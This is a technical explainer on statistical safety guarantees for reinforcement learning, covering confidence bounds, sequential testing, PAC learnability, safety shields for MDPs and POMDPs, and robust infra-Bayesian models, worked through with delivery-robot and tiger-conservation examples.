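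Dividing the permitted error among many estimates widens the margin only modestly, because the margin depends on the logarithm of that error. With 10,000 estimates instead of one, the margin after 4,000 observations grows from 0.026 to 0.043. The main burden is collecting the data, since each estimate needs its own 4,000 observations.

### A risk bound and a confidence

The engineer's claim about the empty short route contains two numbers. The risk of a collision is at most 0.076, and the engineer has 99% confidence in that bound. The first number is about trips, and the second is about the data. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write their guarantees as one probability inside another, which for the robot would be

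Pr_data(Pr_trip(collision) ≤ bound) ≥ 0.99.

The bound varies with the data. If many engineers each collected their own 4,000 runs, we would expect at most 1% of them to report a bound that is too low. This doesn't mean that the figure of 0.076 has a 99% probability of being correct. We would need a prior to assign it a probability.

Adding the two numbers into a single risk of 0.086 would hide what happens if the data are misleading. The true risk could then be well above 0.086 on every trip by every robot that the engineer certified with those data, so a larger fleet wouldn't average out the error.

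Merging the numbers would also hide the trade-off between the bound and the confidence level. The result from the 1,000 runs fails at 99% confidence but passes at 90%, where the upper bound is 0.089. An engineer who reported only "0.089" would leave out the lower confidence level and make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The confidence also applies to only one policy at a time. Suppose a company trains 1,000 policies that all exceed the limit and tests each at 99% confidence. Up to ten would be expected to pass, each with a false certificate. Since training runs can easily produce new policies, a company that tests many and keeps the ones that pass has to divide the permitted error among all the policies it tests.

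### Checking more than once

If the check fails after 1,000 runs and the engineer collects 3,000 more and checks again, either check could give a wrong bound, so the overall confidence may be below 99%. Limiting each check's error probability to 0.5% keeps the overall confidence at 99% or higher, and raises the second upper bound only from 0.076 to 0.077.

Kueffner and colleagues find that most earlier programs for MDPs make this mistake. The programs collect data until the result is precise enough, but they use the whole permitted error probability at every check, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. If the checks continue forever, an ordinary 99% interval is certain, with probability 1, to exclude the true value at some point. This is because the interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, and random fluctuations in the average occasionally exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√*n*.

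How an engineer divides the permitted error among the checks also matters. If the engineer checks after every 1,000 runs and halves the permitted error each time, the margin never falls below 0.019. With the same halving but checks after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 runs, and so on, the margin keeps shrinking towards zero.

Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. One way to construct them resembles betting. To test whether *p* is 0.1, we give an imaginary gambler one unit of money. Before each run, the gambler assigns a probability to each possible result. After the run, we multiply the money by the probability the gambler assigned to the actual result and divide it by the probability of that result if *p* were 0.1. If the gambler always assigns probability 0.05 to a collision, the money is multiplied by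 0.95/0.9 ≈ 1.056 after a safe run and halved after a collision.

If *p* is 0.1, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler doesn't gain on average. By the same reasoning as for the earlier certificates, the probability that the money ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1%. If it reaches 100, the engineer can rule out 0.1 and every higher value with 99% confidence, no matter how often they checked. If the true probability is 0.05, this takes about 280 runs on average, compared with the 1,060 for Hoeffding's inequality.

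In the experiments by Kueffner and colleagues, their program needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the best earlier method.

### What the engineer must know in advance

Intervals alone don't show which transitions are possible, because a finite number of runs can't establish that an unseen transition has probability zero. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability that it eventually does is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 otherwise, and we can't determine which from any finite number of tails.

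The engineer therefore needs either a list of the possible transitions or a positive lower bound on their probabilities. If that bound is 0.001, the engineer can rule out, with 99% confidence, an outcome that hasn't appeared in about 4,600 attempts.

Brázdil and colleagues set out what is enough for a program that can only run the system from its starting state. It needs to know:

- which actions are available in each state, and an upper bound on their total number;
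- whether a given state is a target, such as a collision;
- a positive lower bound on the transition probabilities, after dividing each by the number of actions available in its state.

The algorithm computes the highest probability of reaching a target. For each action, it stores an upper bound that starts at 1 and a lower bound that starts at 0. It repeatedly runs the system, choosing actions with the highest upper bounds. Once it has tried an action often enough, it averages the bounds of the states that followed and adjusts the action's bounds if the average differs enough. It stops when the two bounds for the starting state are close together. Regions where the system can stay forever could prevent the bounds from getting close enough, so a further version detects these regions statistically.

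With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops with correct bounds. But the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of states, because a distant state may affect the starting state only through a long series of unlikely transitions. For a model with ten states, a lower bound of 0.1 on the probabilities, a required precision of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the formula given by Brázdil and colleagues implies that the algorithm would try an action more than 10²⁶ times before first attempting to adjust that action's bounds. They call their bounds "rather impractical" and present the result as a proof that such guarantees are possible.

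The 2025 paper also corrects errors in the 2014 version. One proof had applied a statistical inequality for independent events to dependent events. Together with the mistake that Kueffner and colleagues found, this suggests that a safety case should include a check of the statistical argument as well as the data.

### Why long-run specifications are harder to learn

Reinforcement learning adds the problem of finding a good policy. A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of samples that we can fix in advance. That number may depend on ε, δ and the size of the model, but not on the unknown probabilities.

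Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL specification is PAC-learnable only if one can always tell after a fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies it. "Safe for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "always safe" and "eventually reach the goal" don't. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or reachability specifications.

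Yang and colleagues explain the difficulty with two small models. In each, the agent has two actions. With a tiny probability *p* per step, one action leads to the goal and the other to a bad state; otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two models differ only in which action is which. If *p* is one in a million, an agent that tries 10,000 steps has at most a 1% chance of moving at all, and if it doesn't move, it can only guess which action is which. A wrong guess eventually leads to the bad state with probability 1, while a right one never does. For any number of samples fixed in advance, there is a *p* so small that the agent will probably still have to guess.

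A time limit removes the difficulty. Over 1,000 steps, an event with probability one in a million per step adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so missing it hardly matters. Likewise, the engineer could certify the short route without a lower bound on probabilities because each trip ends and its result is visible. Discounted rewards are similarly PAC-learnable because events in the distant future have almost no effect on the total. Engineers can discount a temporal specification too, but this changes its meaning.

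Keeping the original specification requires knowing something about how quickly the system shows its long-run behaviour. Perez and colleagues measure this by the ε-recurrence time. Every run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time is the number of steps within which a run has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state of such a group twice. For an MDP, it is the longest such time over all memoryless deterministic policies.

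The algorithm treats every action it has rarely tried as if it led to certain success, which makes the agent explore. Once it has tried an action often enough, it uses the observed frequencies instead. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the recurrence time, the size of the model, 1/ε and 1/δ.

An engineer who doesn't know the recurrence time can bound it using the smallest positive transition probability. If that probability is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the bound is about 32,000 steps for three states and about 10¹² for ten. The true time may be far shorter, so direct knowledge of the system can be much more useful than the general formula.

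Another option is to accept what Suilen and colleagues call a best-effort guarantee. The program reports a valid interval whenever it stops, but that interval may be as wide as 0 to 1. This seems acceptable for a safety claim, because the engineer can refuse to certify the policy if the interval is too wide.

### When there is no fixed frequency

All these methods assume that each state and action has a fixed probability distribution and that the data are repeated samples from it. A pedestrian who chooses when to appear may not follow a fixed distribution. Suppose the pedestrian stays away for 4,000 trips and stands on the short route on every later trip. From the first 4,000 trips, the engineer would conclude with 99% confidence that *q* is at most 0.026 and that the short route's risk is at most 0.056, but the risk on the later trips is 0.3.

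Gradual change causes the same problem. If the engineer collects data during the school holidays, when a pedestrian is present on 2% of trips, more data will only make the holiday estimate more precise. If a pedestrian is present on 40% of trips in term time, the short route's risk rises to 0.15.

The engineer can still estimate the parts of the model that are governed by chance, such as how often the robot collides when a pedestrian is present. The model has to leave the pedestrian's presence non-deterministic, or give its probability an uncertainty set wide enough to cover every season. Suilen and colleagues emphasise that collecting data doesn't always shrink an uncertainty set, so an engineer who expects it to is making a further assumption about the real system.

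The robot itself can cause the change. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues study a car that plans its route around a pedestrian. They start from conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. The engineer records many pedestrians, measures how far each strayed from the predicted path, and chooses a radius at least as large as most of those distances. To cover 90% of future pedestrians with 99% confidence, the radius must cover 948 of 1,000 recorded ones under their formula. The car then stays outside that radius around the predicted path.

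This works only if future pedestrians behave like the recorded ones. But a smaller radius lets the car drive closer or faster, and people may then move differently. Data about people crossing in front of a slow car don't apply to a fast car. If the engineer collects new data, the radius changes, and so does the car's behaviour.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this circularity by changing the policy gradually. The car starts with a radius large enough to be safe. After each round of data, they compute a new radius and add an allowance for how far the pedestrian's path could shift in response to the next policy. The guarantee then holds for the next policy before anyone has tested it. In effect, the method treats the pedestrian's reaction as non-deterministic within a limit.

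However, the limit is an assumption that a small change in the car's driving causes only a proportionately small change in the pedestrian's path. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may violate this, because they might wait for one car but step out in front of a slightly slower one.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) calls this kind of change an "endogenous distribution shift" and gives conditions under which repeated recalibration stabilizes. *When Environments Shift* (2026) covers the broader case where the deployment environment differs from the training data for any reason, and likewise concludes that engineers can't simply reuse the old calibration data.

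### When different models fit the same observations

Hidden states cause a problem even if every probability is fixed. Suppose the engineer has only a log of the delivery robot's sensor, with one reading per day, and it shows an alarm on 26% of days. At least two models fit:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Alarm if present | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Alarm if absent | 0.2 | 0.2 |
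| Overall alarm rate | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Risk of the policy that obeys the sensor | 0.068 | 0.108 |

If the days are independent, the two models predict the same logs, so a longer log can't distinguish them. But the policy meets the operator's limit in one model and exceeds it in the other. Even a correct confidence interval for the alarm rate wouldn't help determine whether the policy meets the limit.

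Two papers from 2026 show that this can happen even when the agent acts and records long observation sequences. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* constructs POMDPs with different dynamics that give the same distribution of observations whatever actions the agent takes. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* proves that if a class of models allows two hidden states to produce the same observations, even infinitely many runs may not identify the true model. The ambiguity involves more than the names of the states and can remain even if longer observation sequences carry information about every hidden state.

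How much this ambiguity matters for safety depends on whether the bad event is observed. If collisions are among the observations, any two models that agree on all observations under every policy must also agree on the risk of a collision, so the engineer doesn't need to know which model is true. If the log omits the harm, as the sensor log does, the ambiguity affects the guarantee, and the engineer needs a different kind of data, for example from testing the sensor while somebody is known to be on the path.

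Learning is easier when observations reveal the hidden state. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes algorithms that learn a decoder, which infers the state from the agent's observations. The number of samples these algorithms need is polynomial in the number of hidden states, even if there are far more possible observations, as with camera images. The delivery robot's sensor makes too many errors for such a decoder to work.

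## Can a shield keep an agent safe while it learns?

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and a physical robot's errors can include collisions. Proving that the final policy is safe doesn't prevent collisions during training, because the agent uses thousands of unfinished policies before reaching it. A shield sits between the agent and the environment and blocks or replaces actions so that a safety specification holds. Its guarantee has to hold whatever policy the agent follows, since a learner often starts by choosing actions at random.

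### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats everything outside the agent as non-deterministic. The engineer supplies a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment, which lists what may happen after each action but gives no probabilities. A program then computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. It repeatedly deletes any state in which every available action may lead to a bad or deleted state, as in the search for the zero-risk states of an MDP. The shield permits an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region.

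In one example, the agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry. The open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off at most 1. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds 4. The agent's own task is to save energy, but the shield doesn't need to account for how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, which nobody knows exactly.

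The shield checks one step at a time, which is enough to guarantee safety forever. Every state in the winning region has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent inside, because the program would otherwise have deleted the state. The shield permits only such actions, so the next state is also in the region, and the same reasoning applies there.

The shield also blocks no policy that is safe under the coarse model. If an action may lead out of the region, a bad state can then follow whatever the agent does afterwards, so a policy that takes that action isn't safe. The coarse model may include events that never happen in reality, so the shield may block harmless actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it has to, because each blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits both the model and the observations so far.

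A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or after, by replacing a forbidden choice. With a list, the agent in effect learns in a smaller MDP. If the shield replaces choices instead, the agent may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### What chance breaks

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to disaster, however unlikely, so it would forbid every trip by the delivery robot. Heck and colleagues extend shields to such cases by permitting only the safest actions, those that leave the lowest achievable risk unchanged. If a pedestrian is present with probability 0.1, the robot may take only the short route, which has a risk of 0.075, even though the long route also meets the operator's limit of 0.1.

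A shield can be relaxed by permitting a little extra risk at each step. A common step-wise shield blocks an action only if the action raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a given factor. An example from Heck and colleagues shows how this can fail. An agent goes through three steps. In each of the first two, it can act carefully, at no risk, or hastily, with a 0.1 probability of disaster. The last step has a 0.1 probability of disaster whatever the agent does.

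| Hasty actions | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One | 0.19 |
| Two | 0.271 |

If the limit is 0.2, the agent can take one hasty action without exceeding it, but not two. At either step, a hasty action raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19, a factor of 1.9. A shield that lets the risk double therefore permits both hasty actions, which together exceed the limit. A shield with a maximum factor of 1.5 blocks both, which is stricter than necessary. No factor allows exactly one hasty action, because whether haste is acceptable at the second step depends on what the agent did at the first.

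Making the shield look further ahead doesn't solve this. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes shields that permit an action if the agent can still stay safe for a fixed number of steps with high enough probability. It notes that an agent with such a shield may still reach a state where no action meets that condition.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

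A shield that remembers earlier choices can handle the three-step example, but memory isn't enough in general. Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if every policy meets the limit on risk after the shield's changes, and permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that some models have no shield with both.

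The proof uses a model with two branches. The agent goes left or right at random, with probability 0.5 each. On either branch, it can take a harmless action or one that always ends in disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5.

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 |
| Disastrous | Harmless | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Disastrous | 0.5 |
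| Disastrous | Disastrous | 1 |

Suppose the agent has gone left and is about to take the disastrous action. The shield's only inputs are the path so far and the proposed action. If it blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit because it takes the disastrous action only on the left. A permissive shield must therefore allow the action. By the same argument, it must allow the disastrous action on the right. It then also allows a policy that takes the disastrous action on both sides, which has a risk of 1.

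The argument works for other limits if a random step comes before the branches. For a limit of 0.1, for example, the random step could lead to disaster with probability 0.05, to the two-branch model with probability 0.1, and to safety otherwise. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk inside the two-branch model is at most 0.5.

The difficulty arises because a risk limit applies to the average over all branches, while the shield observes only the branch the agent is on. If the limit is zero, every branch has to be safe by itself, so what the policy would have done on other branches doesn't matter.

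### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A designer can replace the missing information with an assumption about the other branches. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which is correct if the policy acts as safely as possible everywhere off the current path. The shield keeps a running total of extra risk. For each choice, it multiplies the probability of having reached that point by how much the choice raises the lowest achievable risk, then adds the result to the total. It permits the choice if the total does not exceed the risk limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start.

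In the three-step example, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A hasty first action adds 0.09, so the shield permits it. A hasty second action would add another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. In the two-branch model, the allowance is 0.5 and a disastrous action in either branch adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield permits both. The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices along any one path are consistent with some safe policy.

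The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the policy is as dangerous as possible off the current path. It permits a risky choice only if the agent's choices so far keep the risk within the limit under that assumption. In the three-step example, the highest possible risk is 0.271, which is 0.071 over the limit. A careful first action lowers it by 0.081, so the agent may then be hasty at the second step. The agent may never be hasty at the first step, even if it would have been careful later. In the two-branch model, the pessimistic shield blocks the disastrous action on both sides. This shield is always safe, but it blocks many safe policies.

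Saturated shields fall between these two. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. The two-branch model has many. One permits the disastrous action only on the left and another only on the right. A third permits it with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, for a total risk of at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the designer has to decide which safe policies to give up.

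They have no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield, so they approach one gradually. The program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's past choices and permits each one if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The order matters because permitting one choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk to permit a more useful one later.

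The program can also extend the shield while the agent is learning, but only between runs. Suppose it updated the shield at every step in the two-branch model. Whichever branch the agent took, the program would permit the disastrous action there, because nothing on the other branch had used up the allowance. The agent would then reach disaster in every run, even though each version of the shield was safe.

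### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a small corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task. The table shows results for a greedy agent, which ignores safety. Each cell lists the risk, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The step-wise shield shown here limits the absolute increase in risk per step. The last column shows the gradually extended shield, built in advance from a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

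| Task | Limit | No shield | Classical | Step-wise | Gradually extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (85%) |
| Smaller drone task | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Larger drone task | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) |

In the first two rows, the step-wise shield had no effect, and the risk stayed above the limit. In the third row, it did better than the new shield because it met the limit and permitted more. But nothing guaranteed that result. With a limit of 0.05, the same shield let a random agent on this task reach a risk of 0.101.

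The shield that limits the factor by which risk may grow did not help in any of these tasks. In each one, some policy could avoid disaster completely, so the lowest achievable risk was zero at the start. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so the shield allowed no increase in risk and behaved exactly like the classical one. The pessimistic shield was also too strict, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the step-wise shield in the table.

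Extending the shield during operation worked nearly as well as building it in advance. On the larger drone task, with about 87,000 states, this shield permitted 73% of choices at a risk of 0.197. It needed at most about 430 megabytes of extra memory in any task and handled at least 700 decisions per second, which is fast enough for many robots. Memoryless shields were often much stricter. On the larger drone task, the memoryless shield permitted only 16% of the greedy agent's choices, no more than the classical shield did.

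### A shield with a violation budget

All of these shields need exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) develops a shield for robust MDPs, where each transition distribution can be any member of an uncertainty set. The shield tracks a violation budget *y*, the risk the agent may still take from its current state, which starts at the operator's limit.

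At each step, the agent proposes a probability ρ(*a*) for each action. It also divides its budget by stating how much risk, *v*ₐ(*s*′), it wants to have available in each possible next state *s*′. The shield accepts the proposal if

Σₐ ρ(*a*) × maxₚ Σₛ′ *p*(*s*′) × *v*ₐ(*s*′) ≤ *y*,

where *p* ranges over the uncertainty set for the current state and action *a*. In words, the average budget after the step must not exceed the current budget, even for nature's worst choice. Each *v*ₐ(*s*′) must also be at least β(*s*′), an upper bound on the risk that the agent can guarantee from *s*′ against the worst nature. In a bad state, β is 1. Robust value iteration can compute a suitable β.

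Suppose the delivery robot has to make two trips, and the operator accepts a total risk of 0.22. The probability of a pedestrian lies between 0.05 and 0.3, so the short route's worst-case risk is 0.125 and the long route's is 0.1. If the robot takes the short route first, the budget *v* for its second trip must satisfy

0.125 × 1 + 0.875*v* ≤ 0.22,

which gives *v* ≤ 0.109. This is enough for the long route but not for the short one. If the robot takes the long route first, it can have up to 0.133 left for the second trip and may then take either route.

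Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it accepts keeps the risk within the limit whatever nature does. The budget certifies this because it never rises on average and equals 1 in every bad state. They also prove that the agent never gets stuck, because after any sequence of accepted proposals there is another that the shield will accept. Both results require β at the start to be no higher than the limit.

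Their optimality theorem says that for every safe policy, the shield accepts some policy with almost the same expected reward. The loss is at most 2*B*ε, where *B* is a bound on the size of the total reward and

ε = *e* / (*e* + *m*).

Here *e* is the largest error in β, and *m* is the gap between the limit and β at the start, which the theorem requires to be greater than zero. If *e* is 0.001 and *m* is 0.049, ε is 0.02 and the loss is at most 4% of *B*. If β is exact, there is no loss. If the shield uses a simplified model that merges states, the sequence of merged states and actions must also determine the sequence of real states. Otherwise a safe policy might behave differently in two states that the model merges, and the shield couldn't confirm that the policy is safe.

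### How this fits with the impossibility proof

The optimality theorem is compatible with the proof that no shield can be both safe and permissive, despite the apparent contradiction, because the budget-based shield gets more information. In the two-branch model, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it between left and right before it moves to one of them at random. To take the disastrous action on the left, it must assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right. The shield then blocks the disastrous action on the right, because the agent gave up that option in advance.

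For every safe policy, there is a way to divide the budget so that the budget-based shield allows it, but no division works for a policy that is disastrous in both branches. The shield by Heck and colleagues receives only actions, so it cannot take into account what the agent plans for the other branch. The budget-based shield may still block a safe policy that divides its budget badly. A policy trained without a shield doesn't include a division, so an engineer who wants to use it unchanged would have to work one out.

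In practice, the neural network in the program by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sets only the action probabilities. A fixed rule divides the budget by adding the same margin to β in every next state. This keeps the safety guarantee but can lose the guarantee of optimality. In the two-branch model, the rule gives each side a budget of 0.5, so the agent may take the disastrous action with probability at most 0.5 on either side. Suppose the only reward is 1, for taking the disastrous action on the left. The best safe policy always takes that action when it is on the left and earns 0.5 on average, but under the fixed rule the agent can earn only 0.25.

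Two other recent shields also spread a budget over time. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step a risk allowance and switches to a safe backup policy when necessary. The shielded policy stays within the risk limit if the backup policy does so from the start and the allowances add up to no more than the limit. In an endless run the allowances have to shrink, for example 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, which add up to 0.1. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, because it learns to estimate the future cost of each action. If the estimate is off by at most Δ and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the agent may exceed its cost budget by up to γΔ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.001, this is 0.099, or 99 times the error in the estimate.

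### Shields built from estimated probabilities

If nobody knows the transition probabilities, the engineer can build a shield from data. The simplest way is to treat the observed frequencies as exact, but this can easily go wrong. Suppose a pedestrian is present with probability 0.25, so the short route's risk is 0.1125, above the operator's limit of 0.1. The shield will permit the short route if the observed frequency is 0.2 or less. With ten days of records, this happens about 53% of the time.

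Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead put a confidence interval around each probability and build the shield for the resulting interval MDP. The shield's guarantee holds for the real system if all the intervals contain the true values. They chose the intervals so that they could be at least 95% confident of this. The optimality result also holds, with an additional loss that shrinks as the intervals narrow.

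They compared this shield with one built from observed frequencies, using six tasks: two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman. In the standard Pacman task, the ghost could catch the agent with probability at most 0.05. The shield's model left out the coins, which can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways, and had only 4,624 states.

Agents with interval-based shields met the safety requirement in every task. With few samples, they earned less reward than agents whose shield used the true probabilities, but they came close as the number of samples grew. In the version of Pacman where moves sometimes go wrong, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Agents with shields built from observed frequencies often earned more reward but frequently broke the safety requirement when data were limited.

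The tests are weaker evidence of safety than the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and an agent with a 0.1 risk of a violation per episode, twice the standard Pacman limit, would complete all 15 without a violation about one time in five.

These shields also don't keep the agent safe throughout learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took the data for their intervals from a simulator. An engineer without one would need records of earlier runs, and no shield of this kind protects those runs. The risk limit also applies to each run separately, so if the delivery robot trains for 1,000 trips with a collision risk of 0.1 on each, the operator should expect about 100 collisions even if the shield works as specified.

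### When the agent can't see the state

In a POMDP, the shield doesn't receive the current state either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a shield that tracks the belief support, the set of states the agent might be in. After each action and observation, the shield keeps only the states that the action could have led to from the old set and that could have produced the observation. It permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe with probability 1 from every support that may result.

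The shield therefore needs only a list of the possible transitions and observations, without their probabilities. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the list may include transitions that never happen, because these only make the shield more cautious. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the list of transitions must be exact, because otherwise the shield might rely on a route to the goal that doesn't exist.

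Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping from a faster robot. The table shows the average number of safety violations per task for agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm.

| Training | Violations in 5,000 training episodes | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
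| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

An unshielded agent broke the specification in about 63% of training episodes, where it could do so at most once per episode. Agents whose shield was gradually withdrawn had learned most of what it enforced, but they no longer had a safety guarantee.

The shield often made learning faster as well. In the maze, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it found the reward much more often. The shield helped less in the escape task. Random moves reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, and the shield improved the trained agent's performance only slightly. Many of the actions the shield blocked in this task would very rarely have caused a collision.

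A POMDP can have a huge number of supports, so *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the computation manageable by combining smaller shields that limit how many states a support may contain.

A shield based on supports can't help the delivery robot, which can't avoid all risk. The robot would need a shield that permits some risk, which is harder to build when the state is hidden. The optimistic shield uses the lowest achievable risk, which no program can compute for every POMDP. A budget-based shield needs only an upper bound on that risk, which a verified finite-state controller can provide, so it may be more promising for POMDPs.

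## What survives when the world is larger than the model?

A proof about a model applies to the real world only if the model allows for what happens there, and an agent's model almost never does. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. Much of learning theory nevertheless assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses.

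When realizability fails, more data may not help. Suppose the delivery robot considers only models in which a pedestrian is on the short route with a fixed probability *q*, but in reality a child waits there the day after each time the robot takes that route. While the robot alternates between routes, it never meets the child, so its estimate of *q* falls towards zero and the short route appears to have a risk of 0.05. If it then takes the short route every day, the child is there from the second day onwards and the risk is 0.3, so no single value of *q* fits both periods.

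One remedy is to accept an error that grows with the distance between the model and the world. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires the model to be roughly right in every state, but realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Kosoy and Appel, uses hypotheses that fix some features of the world and leave the rest to an adversarial nature. In their framework, a hypothesis *M* gives each action *a* a closed convex set *M*(*a*) of probability distributions over outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution for each action *a* lies in *M*(*a*), whatever has happened so far. Nature may choose a different distribution from the set each time, react to the agent's earlier actions, and follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to describe.

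For the robot, one such hypothesis is that the probability of a collision is 0.1 on the long route and between 0.05 and 0.3 on the short route. This hypothesis is true even though it leaves out the child. Several hypotheses of this kind can be true at once, because a wider set may contain a narrower one.

Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that learns to clean and cook. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and most objects fairly well. But the robot has only a set of distributions for how the people around it behave, and their behaviour may depend on how it has treated them before.

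### A tiger population

A supra-MDP applies this idea to a model with visible states. It is a robust MDP with a loss for each state and action and a discount factor for later losses. Nature sees the agent's action and can choose again at every visit. The uncertainty sets, called credal sets, are closed and convex. The prefix comes from "supremum", because the agent judges an action by the highest expected loss that the credal set allows.

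In a toy example, a conservation group manages a local population of Sumatran tigers, which is either extant or extinct. Each year the group either runs an anti-poaching programme or does nothing and spends the money elsewhere. With the programme, the yearly extinction probability is 0.06. Without it, the probability depends on how well connected the tigers' subpopulations are. The group's best estimates are 0.08 at 50% connectivity and 0.2 at 25%. Connectivity is hard to measure and changes with the supply of prey, so the model allows any probability from 0.08 to 0.2. Extinction is permanent.

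Suppose the group is planning for one year, losing the population counts as a loss of 1, and managing for the year costs *c*. Managing has an expected loss of *c* + 0.06. Doing nothing has an expected loss of at most 0.2, so the group should manage if *c* is below 0.14. If the group knew that connectivity was 50%, the threshold would be 0.02, so not knowing the connectivity raises the highest cost it should accept sevenfold.

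### Merging states

A small supra-MDP can stand in for a much larger MDP. Suppose the true process has three states: tigers in well-connected areas, tigers in poorly connected areas, and no tigers. If the group does nothing, the probabilities are as follows.

| This year | Next year well connected | Next year poorly connected | Next year extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
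| Poorly connected | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

To merge the two living states into "extant", we add up, for each state, the probabilities of ending in either one. The well-connected state leads to "extant" with probability 0.92 and to "extinct" with probability 0.08, while the poorly connected state gives 0.8 and 0.2. The credal set for "extant" consists of these two distributions and all their mixtures, so the extinction probability can be anything from 0.08 to 0.2. If management gives an extinction probability of 0.06 in both living states, the result is the supra-MDP above.

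A loss bound for the small model also holds for the large one, provided that the policy uses only the merged state and the loss assigned to "extant" is at least as high as the loss in either original state. Whatever has happened so far, living tigers are in one of the two original states, so the true extinction probability for the coming year is 0.08, 0.2 or, if we don't know which state they are in, a mixture of the two. The credal set contains all of these values. The large MDP is therefore one of the ways in which nature could behave in the small model, and the bound holds for all of them.

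The bound may be loose. If the group does nothing for two years and the population starts out well connected, the true extinction probability is

0.08 + 0.62 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.19.

In the small model, nature can choose 0.2 in both years, which gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A group with a limit of 0.2 could justify two years of inaction using the large model but not the small one.

In return, nobody has to write down the large model. It could have a million states for prey, weather and disease, and the bound would still hold as long as the yearly extinction probability stayed in the right range in every state with living tigers. That range is still an assumption about the world, and the bound would fail if an epidemic could raise the probability to 0.5.

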